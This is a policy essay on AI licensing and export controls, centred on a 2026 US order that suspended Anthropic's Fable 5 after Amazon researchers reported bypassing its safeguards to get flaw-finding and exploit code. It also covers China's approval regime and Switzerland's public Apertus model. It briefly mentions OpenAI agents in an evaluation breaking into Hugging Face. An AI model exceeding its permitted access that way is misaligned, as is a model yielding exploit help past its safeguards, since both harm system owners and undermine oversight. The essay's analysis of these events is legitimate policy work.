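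Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government never had to defend its reading of the law, so it could still send a similar letter. An order that lasts only a few weeks is hard to test in court, because it can end before a judge rules.

### The evidence behind the order

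Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter cited the risk of foreign military intelligence using the models. The letter did not give the evidence for that risk. Most public information about what triggered the order comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake.

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use a flaw. On 12 June Anthropic said only that the model had identified a few minor, already known flaws. It mentioned the code in a fuller account on 30 June, after reviewing the evidence for two weeks.

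Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the code for the single flaw, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 was blocking as part of its safety margin.

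These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker little new help, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass could do. An administration official cited by Nolan said other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none was as capable as Mythos. Getting far enough past Fable 5's safeguards gives an attacker the capabilities of Mythos, whereas a bypass on Haiku gives only Haiku's.

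The disagreement is therefore over whether an attacker could have extended Amazon's method to reach the more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says the reported method exposed none of them, while Sacks claimed it made a cyber weapon usable. Settling this would take a technical report on repeated attempts to extend the method, and neither side has published one.

Some outsiders have sided with Anthropic. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who said Amazon's researchers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". She had reviewed the findings, so she did not have to rely on Anthropic's description of them, but this is still one person's judgement.

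The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the government's own testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic, which benefits from the quotation, doesn't say when the tests took place. If CAISI thought this of the original safeguards before 12 June, the order is hard to explain. If it reached that view during the talks, the government may have acted before it had this assessment.

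In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that job belonged elsewhere in the department and pointed to CAISI. S&P Global (2026) also reports that he confirmed other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. Export licence applications normally involve the State, Defense and Energy departments.

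Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked for much of the missing evidence. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains twelve questions, with answers requested by 26 June. The members asked for the technical evaluations, and asked whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard and who would decide when access could return. In late July, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it was still unclear what exactly Amazon had claimed or whether anyone independent had checked it. Rasser wants a permanent agency to review such claims.

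Without that evidence, outsiders can't rule out a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the June order by celebrating his decision to drop Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection. Commerce lifted the controls quickly, which is some evidence against a plan to punish the company, though a short punishment would look much the same to outsiders.

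Unnamed sources said officials also believed a group linked to China had already used the bypass. The government never substantiated this suspicion in public, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. If correct, the suspicion would make an emergency order much easier to defend.

### What Anthropic promised

When Lutnick lifted the controls, he listed three commitments from Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

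Anthropic gave more detail the same day. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it said it would give officials early access to the model and its safeguards and have its engineers work alongside government testers. It also promised to tell the government about serious jailbreaks, let officials test the fixes, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

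Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so that companies and officials can agree on how serious a new one is. The draft scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover it

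By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same work. With a shared scale, the two sides could have argued on 12 June about something more specific than whether the flaw was "narrow". The scale would not have settled the argument, because someone still has to assign the scores, and both the developer and a rival who reports a flaw have an interest in the result.

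The promises are voluntary, but they were made under the threat of another order. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Anthropic had a further reason to settle because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the risk of the government switching off its models could have hindered the sale.

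A threat like this adds a term to the release inequality. Suppose another month of testing would lower the chance of a government shutdown by *r*, and a shutdown would cost the firm *L*. The firm now releases early only if

*m* > *p* · *s* · *H* + *r* · *L*

In the invented example, *m* is $1 billion and the firm's expected share of the harm is $0.25 billion. If a shutdown costs $1.5 billion, the firm waits only if another month of testing cuts the chance of a shutdown by more than 50 percentage points. An 18-day suspension of one model would probably cost less than $1.5 billion in lost sales, although a company about to list its shares has more to lose.

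The threat also works only if testing makes a shutdown less likely. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government's help and still received the letter. If companies conclude that orders depend on personal contacts, they will put their effort into political relationships. They might also become less willing to tell officials about flaws, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the order.

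### OpenAI's limited release

Officials also influenced who first got OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Semafor reported that OpenAI released it to a short list of partners on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. Mayer Brown quotes an announcement from the same day in which a developer said it had previewed its new models' capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, was starting with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Mayer Brown doesn't name the developer, but the details match OpenAI's release.

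How much control the government had is less certain. Semafor called the partners "government-approved". The developer said that officials asked for a limited release and knew who was on the list, but did not say that they approved each name. In its statement, the company called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards wider release within weeks. OpenAI also complained that such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

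Nobody has reported an export order against OpenAI, and the government may not have needed one, because two weeks earlier it had shown that it would shut down a model whose developer refused a request. The executive order's voluntary scheme had started to work rather like a licensing system, but without published criteria or an appeals body.

### Why the licence became a ban

Anthropic could have kept serving Americans in June if it had known which users were American. It knew which account each request came from, and often roughly where the user was, but neither shows nationality. Blocking foreign IP addresses would have cut off Americans abroad and missed foreigners in the United States, whom the order also covered.

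A Systembolaget cashier can check a customer's identity card before selling a bottle, but Anthropic would have had to build an equivalent check for its hosted models. An ordinary photo ID would not have been enough, because an American driving licence usually doesn't show whether its holder is a citizen, a permanent resident or a student on a visa. Users would have had to send in passports or residence papers, and many Americans have no passport.

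The check also has to be very accurate if each mistake is expensive. Suppose a subscriber is worth $20 a month to the provider, and each foreign subscriber it serves by mistake brings a $300,000 fine that month. If a share *e* of the subscribers it accepts are in fact foreign, serving them pays only if

$20 > *e* × $300,000, or *e* < 1 in 15,000

Suppose 5% of applicants from inside the United States are foreign persons. If the provider asked applicants to declare their nationality and 2% of the foreign persons lied, about one accepted subscriber in 950 would be foreign, which is far too many. A document check that missed 0.1% of foreign applicants would reduce this to about one in 19,000, which is just good enough. Without any check, the only sensible choice is to switch the model off, as Anthropic did.

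Checking the subscriber is not enough when the customer is a business. Legion is an American company and would have passed such a check, but its Canadian developers would still have needed a licence. Other businesses build Claude into products for their own customers, whom Anthropic has never dealt with. A nationality rule would have to bind all of these companies and the cloud resellers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

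Lutnick's second letter avoided the problem by naming organisations and expressly allowing their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic only had to check which organisation an account belonged to, which it could do from its own records. The disadvantage was that the list covered a little over 100 institutions, whereas Anthropic had said Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people.

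A government that wants a nationality rule could give providers several months to build the checks, but that would not help in an emergency, when the government wants to stop a danger the same day. Even with perfect checks, nationality would be a poor guide to the danger that Lutnick described. The rule cut off Canadian programmers and British safety testers but would have allowed an American criminal to keep using the models, and a foreign intelligence service could probably find an American to open an account.

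The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 during the talks instead screens requests, regardless of who makes them. A narrower order on 12 June could have required something similar, such as sending every request involving software flaws to the older Opus 4.8 until Anthropic repaired the safeguards. Programmers would have had worse service for two weeks, but everybody else could have kept using Fable 5.

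## Licences to serve the public in China and in American proposals

The June order restricted foreigners' access to two models, and Anthropic had to comply the same day. By contrast, under a permanent system in force since August 2023, China requires a company to get official clearance before offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, but not before serving customers abroad. The United States has no such requirement, although OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive and several policy writers have proposed some kind of compulsory review before release.

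### How a Chinese service gets clearance

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice includes almost every public chatbot.

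The procedure is officially a filing, but it works much like a licence because the CAC can send an application back and the company can't lawfully open the service until the CAC accepts it.

A company in Hangzhou that has trained its own chatbot first tests the training data and the chatbot's answers, or pays a testing firm to do it. It then sends the results and a description of the model and its data to the provincial internet office. The provincial office checks the documents, tries out the model and passes the application to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision. This commonly takes several months. A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model only has to register with the provincial office and show users the model's name and filing number.

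China's cybersecurity standards committee published the main tests in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or damaging national unity. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine. The main pass marks are:

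| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a provider from refusing everything that touches on politics, because the sample must include questions about China's political system and history. This limits the sort of overblocking that Anthropic accepted with Fable 5's safety margin. But the provider writes its own question bank, so it can choose fairly easy questions.

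These pass marks suit embarrassing answers better than catastrophic ones. A model that answers 5% of forbidden questions passes. If each rephrasing of a question had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 14 times would succeed about half the time:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%

That may be tolerable for a rude joke about a politician, but not for instructions that could help someone build a weapon. The listed risks also have little to do with a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, which is what worried Anthropic about Mythos.

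By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services, 238 of them during that year, and provincial offices had registered another 105 apps. By November 2025 the CAC's total had passed 600. Clearance is evidently not rare, but outsiders can't calculate an approval rate because the CAC publishes the names of accepted services and not of rejected ones.

App stores do much of the enforcement. Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store in August 2023, just before the measures took effect. Since September 2025, app stores have had to ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and check how it labels its output. The CAC reported removing more than 3,500 AI apps, mini-programs and agents in the first part of a 2025 campaign. Local offices also act against websites, as Chongqing's did when it ordered a company to stop offering ChatGPT without clearance. The CAC can ask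 network operators to block services based abroad.

Companies that use a model only internally are exempt, as are research laboratories that don't serve the public. People who run a downloaded model at home don't need clearance either.

### The comparison with tobacco

China controls cigarettes much more tightly than chatbots. The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration regulates the trade, and the China National Tobacco Corporation makes and wholesales nearly all cigarettes. The two are effectively one organisation. More than five million shops hold retail licences, and each must buy its stock from the local state wholesaler. The state also plans how many cigarettes the factories make.

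The tobacco monopoly controls the whole distribution channel, but the CAC's filing system controls only entry to the market and gives the CAC none of these powers over quantity. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies own their models, set their own prices, keep the revenue and reach their customers without going through a state wholesaler. Once a chatbot has cleared the filing, it can grow from a thousand users to a hundred million without needing permission for each additional user.

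Even so, the tobacco monopoly is weak evidence that state control reduces harm. Its taxes and profits came to about 1.6 trillion yuan (roughly $220 billion) in 2024, and Chinese smokers still smoke more than two trillion cigarettes a year, over 40% of the world total. Sweden also collects a lot of tax on alcohol, but it forbids its state shops from trying to increase sales. A government that wants a product to sell may use its control over how it is sold to protect its own income. China has no comparable income from AI, but it wants its AI companies to succeed, which gives officials some reason to keep granting approvals.

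China applies stricter rules to e-cigarettes and AI services at home than abroad. It bans domestic sales of fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes but lets factories make them for export. Likewise, an AI company that serves only users abroad does not have to make the filing.

That exemption came under some pressure in 2026, amid discussion of whether China should restrict exports of its leading models. The filing system was not designed for foreign sales and would be little help, but China has a separate catalogue of technologies that need permission to be exported. In 2020 China added personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would check whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese roots, complied with export rules.

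A restriction on hosted access would be fairly easy to apply, because the developer could close its foreign accounts. It could also stop developers from publishing new weights, but it could not recall copies that foreigners already have. Chinese companies would also lose foreign customers. If China limited its best models to domestic users, American opponents of strict controls would have somewhat less reason to warn, as they often do, that customers will switch to Chinese models.

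### What exists in the United States

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering having agencies such as the National Security Agency review new models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the plan resembled the Biden-era testing rules that President Trump had called "radical". Trump then withdrew an ambitious draft and signed a weaker one, according to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford.

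The result was Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order directed the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities before designing the voluntary testing scheme. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department's letter took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme had become compulsory preapproval in practice. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out that the letter came before the classified testing could have started. The compulsion therefore came from export law, not the new programme, though the difference would matter little to a developer deciding whether to volunteer.

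The order required the framework by 1 August. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* asked Commerce to include public criteria for restricting a model already in use. The criteria would define the dangerous capabilities, distinguish a repairable bug from an emergency, and set a notice period and a route of appeal. But the White House refused to publish its framework, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes control of AI policy shifting from technology entrepreneurs to the intelligence agencies. Keeping a benchmark secret has one advantage, since developers can't train a model to pass it, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules on notice and appeal.

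On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't require government approval for release.

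In October Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton's job includes planning responses to threats that AI makes possible, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The force's vice chair, Emil Michael, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, But What About the Government?* objects that nobody has named an agency to check the companies' commitments or defined when a company has broken them.

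The president may also lack the authority to create a compulsory review without Congress. The Civitas Institute argues that he has no legal basis for one, citing the 1952 Supreme Court decision that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Congress could grant the authority, but Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects a struggle even after large Democratic gains in November. If Democrats held 56 Senate seats and 250 House seats, a bill would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so it would need at least 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives.

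California may act sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended letting the state order an emergency shutdown of a model and placing independent evaluators in every major AI company, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Neither proposal was law when the legislature prepared to return on 7 December. A shutdown power differs from a licence because the developer can release a model without the state's prior approval, and the state acts only if something goes wrong.

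### Who could stop a release

The American proposals disagree most about whether the examiner can block a release. Rasser would give a new agency that power, subject to tight limits. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require an evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, but leave the decision to release with the developer.

| | Rasser's agency | OpenAI's blueprint |
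|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release of a frontier model, or a credible and urgent threat | Public release of one of the most capable models |
| Examiner | New agency built on CAISI, with accredited outside evaluators | CAISI |
| Standard | How serious an independently validated problem is | No pass mark, only recommended repairs |
| Deadline | 30 days, or 72 hours for a first emergency decision | To be set by law, with release allowed if CAISI misses it |
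| Remedy | From a patch to an emergency restriction | Publication of the findings and the developer's response |
| Appeal | Courts | Nothing to appeal, because CAISI cannot block release |

Under Rasser's plan, Amazon's report about Fable 5 on 11 June would have started a 72-hour check of that one claim. The agency would have tested the model before release, so it could have compared the bypass with its earlier results. If the bypass was narrow, Anthropic would have had to patch it and monitor for further use. More serious findings could have led to narrower access, then temporary restrictions, and, only in an acute emergency, something like the actual order. The agency would have had to publish a written decision within 30 days, and any order would have lapsed if the agency missed its deadline.

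A 72-hour check requires qualified staff. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, and cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, a respectable number for its size, but a compulsory deadline would be harder to meet than a voluntary one.

Missed deadlines matter a great deal in OpenAI's design because they allow a developer to release its model without a finished evaluation. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision analysis of the blueprint, Khan (2026) concludes that the requirement binds only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. If CAISI could examine three models at once and all five leading American developers submitted one in the same month, two of them could release their models before CAISI had finished evaluating them.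 A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would therefore have a reason to submit when CAISI was busy. However, OpenAI wants Congress to fund CAISI first and to introduce the requirement only once CAISI is ready.

The blueprint would still have some effect without a veto. Federal agencies could not use unevaluated AI systems, so a developer that wanted government customers would have to take part. Published findings could also embarrass a developer or help someone sue it. Khan replies that the blueprint leaves liability as a single principle for Congress to work out.

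OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. California's SB 53 is already in force, whereas CAISI has no agreed way to measure some of the risks the federal law would cover. Khan warns that if Congress cancelled the state rules before the federal ones were ready, there could be years with neither.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed stronger controls than either plan. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile conservative commentary, summarises the five principles for legislation that he set out in late November. Developers would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. A government agency or a licensed tester would then examine it, and the government could block training, internal use or commercial release if the risk was unacceptable.

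A licence that also covers internal use closes a large gap. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an evaluation and had not been sold to any customer, so a licence that applied only at the point of sale would not have stopped them.

Other proposals also cover what happens before release. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on development as well as deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants developers to report confidentially every quarter on how far AI has automated their research, and to report important changes within four business days. The government would then learn about a fast-moving developer before that developer had anything to sell.

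*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows from nuclear safety. Within six months, federal laboratories and agencies would publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. With published levels, developers would know before release how much protection the government expected, which they could not know under the June order.

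U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. A discussion draft has no legal force and is mainly a way to get comments before introducing a formal bill.

### Is AI too broad for one licensing body?

The Food and Drug Administration judges a drug for particular illnesses, but a frontier model can do work as varied as reviewing contracts and writing software, and no examiner could test everything people will do with it. Governments could instead regulate the uses, through the bodies that already oversee medicine or banking. But as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, rules on uses can be even more burdensome than rules on models. A small clinic, for example, would have to show that its use of AI was safe, although it knows far less about the model than the developer does.

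A licensing body doesn't need to judge every use of the technology it licenses. Aviation regulators certify that an aircraft is safe to fly without reviewing the purpose of each passenger's trip. An AI licensing body could similarly test for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and leave cases of bad legal advice to the courts.

This answer works only if the examiner can measure those dangers. Khan notes that two of the main dangers in OpenAI's blueprint, loss of control and AI that improves itself, have no accepted measure. An examiner could refuse a licence because a model failed a cyberattack test, but there is not yet a comparable score for loss of control. For now, inspections and incident reports suit these dangers better than a pass mark does.

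Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want a new agency with a much broader remit, covering competition and data protection as well as safety. That could be a good way to regulate technology companies, but it would worsen the breadth problem if the same officials also had to rule on a model within 30 days.

### Capture and political punishment

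Regulators often depend on the industry for expertise, and over time they may come to serve it. Hot Air accuses Amodei of wanting this, with evaluators from organisations that Anthropic's founders and investors have funded. Few people can test a frontier model and many of them have ties to a developer, though the accusation isn't evidence that the evaluators would be dishonest. Khan has a similar worry about OpenAI's blueprint, because CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it tests.

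Capture could also keep new competitors out. A frontier model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so even a $10 million review would add little to a developer's costs. Delay may hurt a newcomer more, since it has no older products to sell while it waits. Khan advises looking at where the law sets the threshold and who pays. A low threshold would cover many companies that pose almost no catastrophic risk.

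Rasser replies that the June shutdown was itself a case of capture, because a competitor's private report led to it and no independent body checked the claim. He wants staggered terms for the agency's leaders, several competing evaluators, conflict-of-interest rules, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. These protections are sensible, but he goes too far in claiming that any statutory agency would carry strictly less risk of capture than the present system. Companies have much more reason to spend years trying to influence a permanent agency that rules on every release than an official who might intervene once.

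Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could recruit experts more easily because the companies could pay for them, but the companies would also have more influence over its decisions.

Political punishment is harder to prevent through institutional design. The Cato Institute (2026) wrote in July that nobody knew what had made the restricted models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. An official who dislikes a company can use such vagueness to conceal that motive. Written findings and fixed deadlines would make that harder, but a fixed term protects an agency head only if the president can't dismiss them early.

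China's tests are published and fairly precise, but they still enforce political control because the government included its political aims in the list of risks. Clear rules make arbitrary decisions harder, but the rules themselves can still be bad. An American law would therefore have to limit what the examiner may test as well as set a deadline for its decision. The Cato Institute worries that, without such a limit, an administration could punish a company for a model it considered "too woke".

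### The licence as a limit on speech

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that restricting public access to a model, whether as a hosted service or as open weights, would count as an administrative prior restraint. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that it protects generated text mainly because people use models as tools for expression.

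Prior restraint can be legal. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship procedure in the case of Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore cinema manager who had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. But the court indicated that a procedure could be lawful if it required the censor either to approve a film quickly or to go to court, where the censor would bear the burden of proof and a judge would rule promptly.

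Rasser's plan meets much of that test, since it puts the burden of proof on the government, holds it to short deadlines and provides for judicial review. But Freedman required the censor to go to court, and an AI statute that left this to the developer would be easier to challenge. OpenAI's evaluation is less open to challenge because it can't block anything, although a compulsory wait for the results would still delay anything people might have used the model to say.

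A judge would probably be more willing to uphold a licence that tested for help with nerve agents than one that tested for political bias. Testing for a narrow list of dangers makes the examination manageable and easier to defend in court.

### What happens to the reward

A licence affects the release decision much as the threat of a shutdown does, except that the developer loses *t* months of sales while it repairs a model that the examiner has refused. If another month of testing raises the chance of approval by *a*, the developer does the extra testing, roughly, only if

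*p* · *s* · *H* + *a* · *t* · *m* > *m*

In the invented example, *m* is $1 billion and *p* · *s* · *H* is $0.25 billion. If a refusal delays deployment by three months, another month of testing is worthwhile to the developer only if it raises the chance of approval by more than 25 percentage points. If *m* doubles to $2 billion, this threshold rises only to about 29 points, because a refusal also costs more. The licence therefore keeps much of its effect as models become more lucrative. When the examiner can't refuse approval, as in OpenAI's blueprint, *t* is zero and the developer faces the original inequality, apart from any embarrassment over the findings.

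The calculation also shows that the developer gains by raising its chance of approval, which amounts to making the model safer only if the examiner tests for the right things. Rasser mentions that certification could help American companies win foreign customers, which would give them another reason to care about the certificate itself.

Once a company is approved, the licence does not affect its incentive to sell. In May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its approved models by 97%, and Baidu made two of its models free within hours. Both companies had cleared the filing system and wanted as many customers as possible. A cautious regulator may even strengthen the incentive by approving few suppliers, since each licence holder then has fewer rivals and can charge more. To weaken it, the government would have to attach something else to the licence, such as a limit on profit or a tax on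 sales.

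## Models built and served by public bodies

Under a licence, private companies build AI models and keep the profits. A public body can instead build a model and offer it free or at cost. Swiss public institutions have done this with Apertus, a family of open-weight language models. They have no shareholders pressing for an early release, but they also have very little control over who uses Apertus, because anyone can download it.

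### How Switzerland built Apertus

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which owns the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. They released the first version in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). Version 1.5, which CSCS (2026) announced on 24 July 2026, can also process images and audio.

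The ETH Board, which oversees both universities, gave the wider Swiss AI programme about CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, in addition to computing time on Alps. According to LM Studio's *apertus v1.5*, a download page for the model, training used 4,096 Nvidia chips over six months. If every chip had run continuously, the total would be about 18 million chip-hours, worth $45 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. The real figure is probably much lower, because no project keeps that many chips busy continuously for six months.

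The team's data rules are stricter than the law requires in many countries. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that they trained only on openly available data and excluded material with restrictive licences. Where website owners had opted out of automated collection, they also excluded copies of the pages that others had collected earlier. The team published the training code, the data sources and a charter of the values it wanted the model to follow.

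Outsiders can therefore check much of the work. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside assessment of the team's public summary of its training data, scored the summary 87 out of 100 for transparency but gave the general information section only 48 for clarity.

Apertus has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell it. Several organisations run it for users who don't want to run it themselves. The telecoms company Swisscom, which is majority-owned by the Swiss state, offered it to business customers from the start, according to PCtipp's *Schweizer KI-Sprachmodell Apertus ist verfügbar*. The supercomputing centre runs it for Swiss academics. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes a public chat service that lets people use the smaller model without logging in. A private company, Phoeniqs, hosts Apertus in Zurich and Basel, according to Swiss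 IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*. Private hosts can set their own prices and keep what they earn, so a publicly developed model can still be sold for profit.

### What Apertus can and can't do

The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* home page calls the models competitive with top open models of the same size. That is roughly true of other models whose makers publish everything, including the data, but not of open-weight models in general. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Xu and colleagues report these scores for models before their final training as assistants:

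| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 70 billion | 36.0% |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70 billion | 43.8% |
| OLMo 3, also fully open | 32 billion | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5, open weights only | 27 billion | 78.0% |

Qwen3.5 27B, from Alibaba, is less than half the size of the larger Apertus model and scores 34 points higher. Qwen3.5 27B is itself well behind the best commercial systems, so Apertus must be even further behind them. The size of that gap is uncertain because the Apertus team compared its work almost entirely with other open models. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch, according to Swissinfo's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr*.

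Apertus does much better at translating into Switzerland's smaller languages. Bilingual raters, who did not know which model produced each translation, scored the results from 0 to 100. For German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 scored 77.1. EuroLLM, a European model nearly three times its size, scored 3.5, and a similarly sized model from the French company Mistral scored zero. For English into Turkish, EuroLLM beat Apertus by 84.0 to 75.7. The raters came from among the researchers and their professional contacts, which is a weakness but can hardly explain a gap of more than 70 points.

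The one comparison with an Anthropic model is much less informative. On a test of 911 texts that are deliberately difficult to translate, the smaller Apertus model scored 1.32%, ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the larger one scored 0.66%. If the score is the share of texts a model passed, the two Apertus models differed by about six texts.

The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate official documents, including sensitive ones from its migration office, without sending them to a commercial provider. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus on questions about city services and found that version 1.5 followed instructions better than the previous version. But Liip had still not used Apertus for a client, mainly because its answers stuck less closely to the supplied sources than those of commercial models.

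### Spain and Singapore

Spain's ALIA programme resembles the Swiss one. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public research institute, trained a 40-billion-parameter model from scratch on its MareNostrum 5 computer and released it under Apache 2.0. The model covers 35 European languages, with an emphasis on Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician.

Singapore has mostly chosen the cheaper method of adapting models that others have already trained. AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapts them to Southeast Asian languages under the name SEA-LION. It has used models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, and now also uses Apertus. Singapore committed S$70 million to the national language-model programme that includes this work. Adaptation saves most of the training cost, and SEA-LION improves whenever a better starting model appears. But the licence depends on the starting model, and AI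 Singapore can't inspect the training data of most of these models. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that it chose Apertus partly because Apertus is one of the few models with fully open data.

### A public option

A public option is a state or non-profit provider that customers can choose over its private competitors. The term comes from American debates about health insurance. Schneier's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* describes it as a counterbalance to corporate AI, not a replacement. In *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) propose a federal agency that would build general-purpose models and offer them to all American consumers at a reasonable price. They expect that private companies would then have to match the agency's price, quality and ethical standards.

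How far it would hold down prices depends on how good the public model is. Suppose the public provider charges *C* for a million tokens, and the private model's better answers are worth an extra *g* to the customer. The customer buys the private model only if its price *P* satisfies

*P* < *C* + *g*

If *C* is $2 and the better model saves a programmer an extra $20 of work, the private company can charge up to $22. For a routine summary, the better model might be worth only $1 more, so the company can charge at most $3. A weak public model therefore restrains prices for easy work but has almost no effect on prices for hard work.

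Private open-weight models already do some of this. The Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cost less than $2 in early 2026, so a public model priced at $2 would not have helped customers willing to use MiniMax. A public option would matter more to customers who can't use Chinese models. It would also matter more if the companies behind the cheap models stopped publishing them.

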